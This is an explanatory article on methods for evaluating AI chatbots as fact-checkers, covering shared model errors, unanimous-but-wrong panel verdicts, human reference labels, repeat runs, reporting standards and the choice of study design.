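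Comparing models on different claims can also mislead. Jordanov and colleagues report how often each model matched the majority of the other four, which was 86% for Claude and 84% for Grok. Each figure covers only the claims on which the other four had a clear majority, and there were 680 of these for Claude and 709 for Grok. The two sets overlap but aren't identical, so the 2-point gap may come from the claims rather than the models. In the May version, Jordanov gives this as a reason for not running significance tests. Anyone with the claim-level data can avoid the problem by using only the claims that are in both models' sets.

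### Why matching verdicts can all be wrong

How safe it is to treat a panel's unanimous verdicts as correct depends on how independent the models' mistakes are, since there is no disagreement to reveal a mistake they all make.

If five models each correctly judge 90% of claims as True or False, and their errors are independent, all five will be right on 59% of claims and all five will be wrong on 0.001%. Only about one unanimous verdict in 59,000 will be wrong.

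Now suppose that for 5% of claims, the web is full of copies of the same mistaken article, and every model follows it. Each model is still right on 90% of claims overall, so it errs on only another 5%. All five are right on about 72.5% of claims and wrong together on 5%, so about one unanimous verdict in 15 is false. The panel disagreement rate has fallen from 41% to 22.5%, so the shared mistakes make the panel look more reliable even though no model has become more accurate.

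Several recent results suggest that models share mistakes. When NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in 2025 on the rumour about a Chinese cargo plane, six repeated it. Full Fact's tests of five models before publication listed 33 errors, which accounted for 60 wrong answers, so a claim that misled at least one model misled almost two on average. But without the total number of questions, nobody can calculate how much overlap to expect by chance.

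Models can also share a bias, such as almost never answering "not enough information", and then they tend to fail on the same kind of claim. Similarly, the judges in FactArena agreed with their panel's majority more often than the panel's joint vote agreed with human judgement.

A panel of models from different companies is probably still better than several copies of one model, but five such models don't give five independent verdicts. Jordanov writes that Lenz's unanimous verdicts probably include shared blind spots. That seems likely, but the study had no reference verdicts to test this against.

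### What human-labelled claims add

Human verdicts let an evaluator find out which model was right when two disagreed, and how often all the models were wrong together. Instead of labeling every claim, people could label a random sample of the claims on which all the models agreed and a larger random sample of the rest.

Suppose a model turned out to be wrong on 4% of the unanimous sample and 35% of the disputed sample. In Lenz's August set, 37% of claims were unanimous and 63% were disputed, so the model's overall error rate would be:

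0.37 × 4% + 0.63 × 35% = 24%

The sample of unanimous verdicts that experts check can't be tiny. If they checked 100 and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

At least two people should judge each claim, working independently and without seeing the models' answers. Their rate of disagreement then provides a human baseline, and they can resolve the mismatches through discussion. They also need a way to record that the evidence doesn't settle a claim or that two labels are equally good. Otherwise the answer key will contain forced guesses, just as the models' verdicts do.

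High agreement between coders doesn't by itself show that they checked carefully. DeVerna and colleagues had two coders compare 100 machine-written summaries with the original articles. One coder rated all 100 faithful, and the other found minor inaccuracies in three. They agreed on 97%, but chance agreement was also 97%, so Cohen's kappa is zero. The summaries may well have been excellent, but the researchers could have tested whether the coders would notice a bad one by including a few with deliberate errors.

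Reference verdicts also make repeat runs more useful, because an evaluator can count the questions a model gets right every time. Faghih and colleagues did this with paraphrases, separately counting the questions a model got right under every wording and those it got right under at least one. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test that scores models on whether they answer easy questions correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

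Such scores depend on the number of tries. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly has a 97% chance of being right three times in a row, but only a 37% chance of being right a hundred times in a row.

### What a report should state

Most of what readers need to interpret a disagreement figure fits on a page or in a data file:

| What to publish | Why readers need it |
| --- | --- |
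| Pairwise rates as well as the panel rate | The panel rate rises as the panel grows |
| Size of the splits | True against Mostly True may matter little; True against False usually matters a lot |
| Abstentions and failed answers, by model | Readers can rescore them or leave them out |
| Full prompts, with any label definitions | Readers can see what the models had to decide |
| Model versions and settings | Search, reasoning level and temperature can all change a verdict |
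| Dates of the claims and of the runs | The right answer and the available evidence change over time |
| Pages the models retrieved | Readers can look for leaked verdicts and poor sources |
| Every verdict from every run, claim by claim | Others can run paired tests, merge labels and read the disputed claims |

Malformed responses are easy to overlook. DeVerna and colleagues got 1,035 of them, 675 from the smallest Llama model. They used another model to extract the intended labels, then checked 109 of these by hand and found no mistakes. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the smallest Llama model's low score isn't due to formatting.

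Settings are harder to document for public apps than for models that researchers reach through an API. NewsGuard lists subscription tier, location, language and previous conversations among the factors that can change a chatbot's answer. An evaluator can at least use new accounts and record these details.

The date on which a model runs can affect its verdict even if the prompt specifies a date. Lenz asked its August panel to judge each claim as of the day a user submitted it, which could be as early as 1 May. A model that ran shortly before the 22 July data snapshot could have found pages almost 12 weeks newer than the claim. One model might have used that later evidence while another ignored it because of the date in the prompt. Any resulting difference in their verdicts would count as disagreement about the claim, even though the models had followed different rules about evidence.

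Researchers can check retrieved pages for source reliability and political lean as well as leakage. DeVerna and colleagues compared the sites that the GPT search models cited with ratings of reliability and political audience. Most were rated highly reliable, but the citations leaned towards sites that Democrats share more than Republicans do, even when PolitiFact was excluded. This doesn't show that the verdicts were biased, but other researchers could test whether they were.

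Lenz does well on much of this list. It publishes the prompts, the settings, the pairwise rates, the size of the splits and a file with every claim and verdict. The main omission is repeat runs.

### The case for simple tests

Most people ask one chatbot once, in their own words, with the default settings. A crossed design controls nearly all of these factors. It can explain why verdicts differ, but its average over eight conditions may not match any user's experience.

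A simple test uses the product as the public finds it, including the search engine, the hidden instructions and any recent changes the company has made. Full Fact reports that Grok mistook footage of a fire in Glasgow for an incident in Tel Aviv. Someone who saw that answer was misled whether the error came from the model, the search or random variation.

Simple tests are also quick enough to run while a false claim is still spreading, and they leave money for expert judges. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They found that the assistants routinely misrepresented news content in every language. A fully crossed design on that scale would have multiplied the journalists' work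 by eight, even without repeat runs.

The choice of design should follow from the question:

| Question | Suitable design |
| --- | --- |
| Would another chatbot give me a different answer? | Users' own words, default settings, pairwise rates |
| Is the difference more than random variation? | Repeat runs and excess disagreement |
| Do search, wording or labels cause it? | Crossed design |
| Can a model weigh evidence? | The same saved pages for every model, without published verdicts |
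| How often is a model right? | Verdicts from people who haven't seen the models' answers |
| Is it as good as a fact-checker? | Several fact-checkers with the same claims, labels and evidence |
| Does it resist false stories? | False stories mixed with similar true ones, with separate results for each type of prompt |

An evaluator can combine two of these without running both on every question. For example, 1,500 ordinary questions, each asked once, would show what users get. A random 300 of them could then go through the crossed design, with two runs of each combination. That smaller set would probably be too small to detect a five-point effect, but it should show whether most of the disagreement comes from the label set or from random variation.
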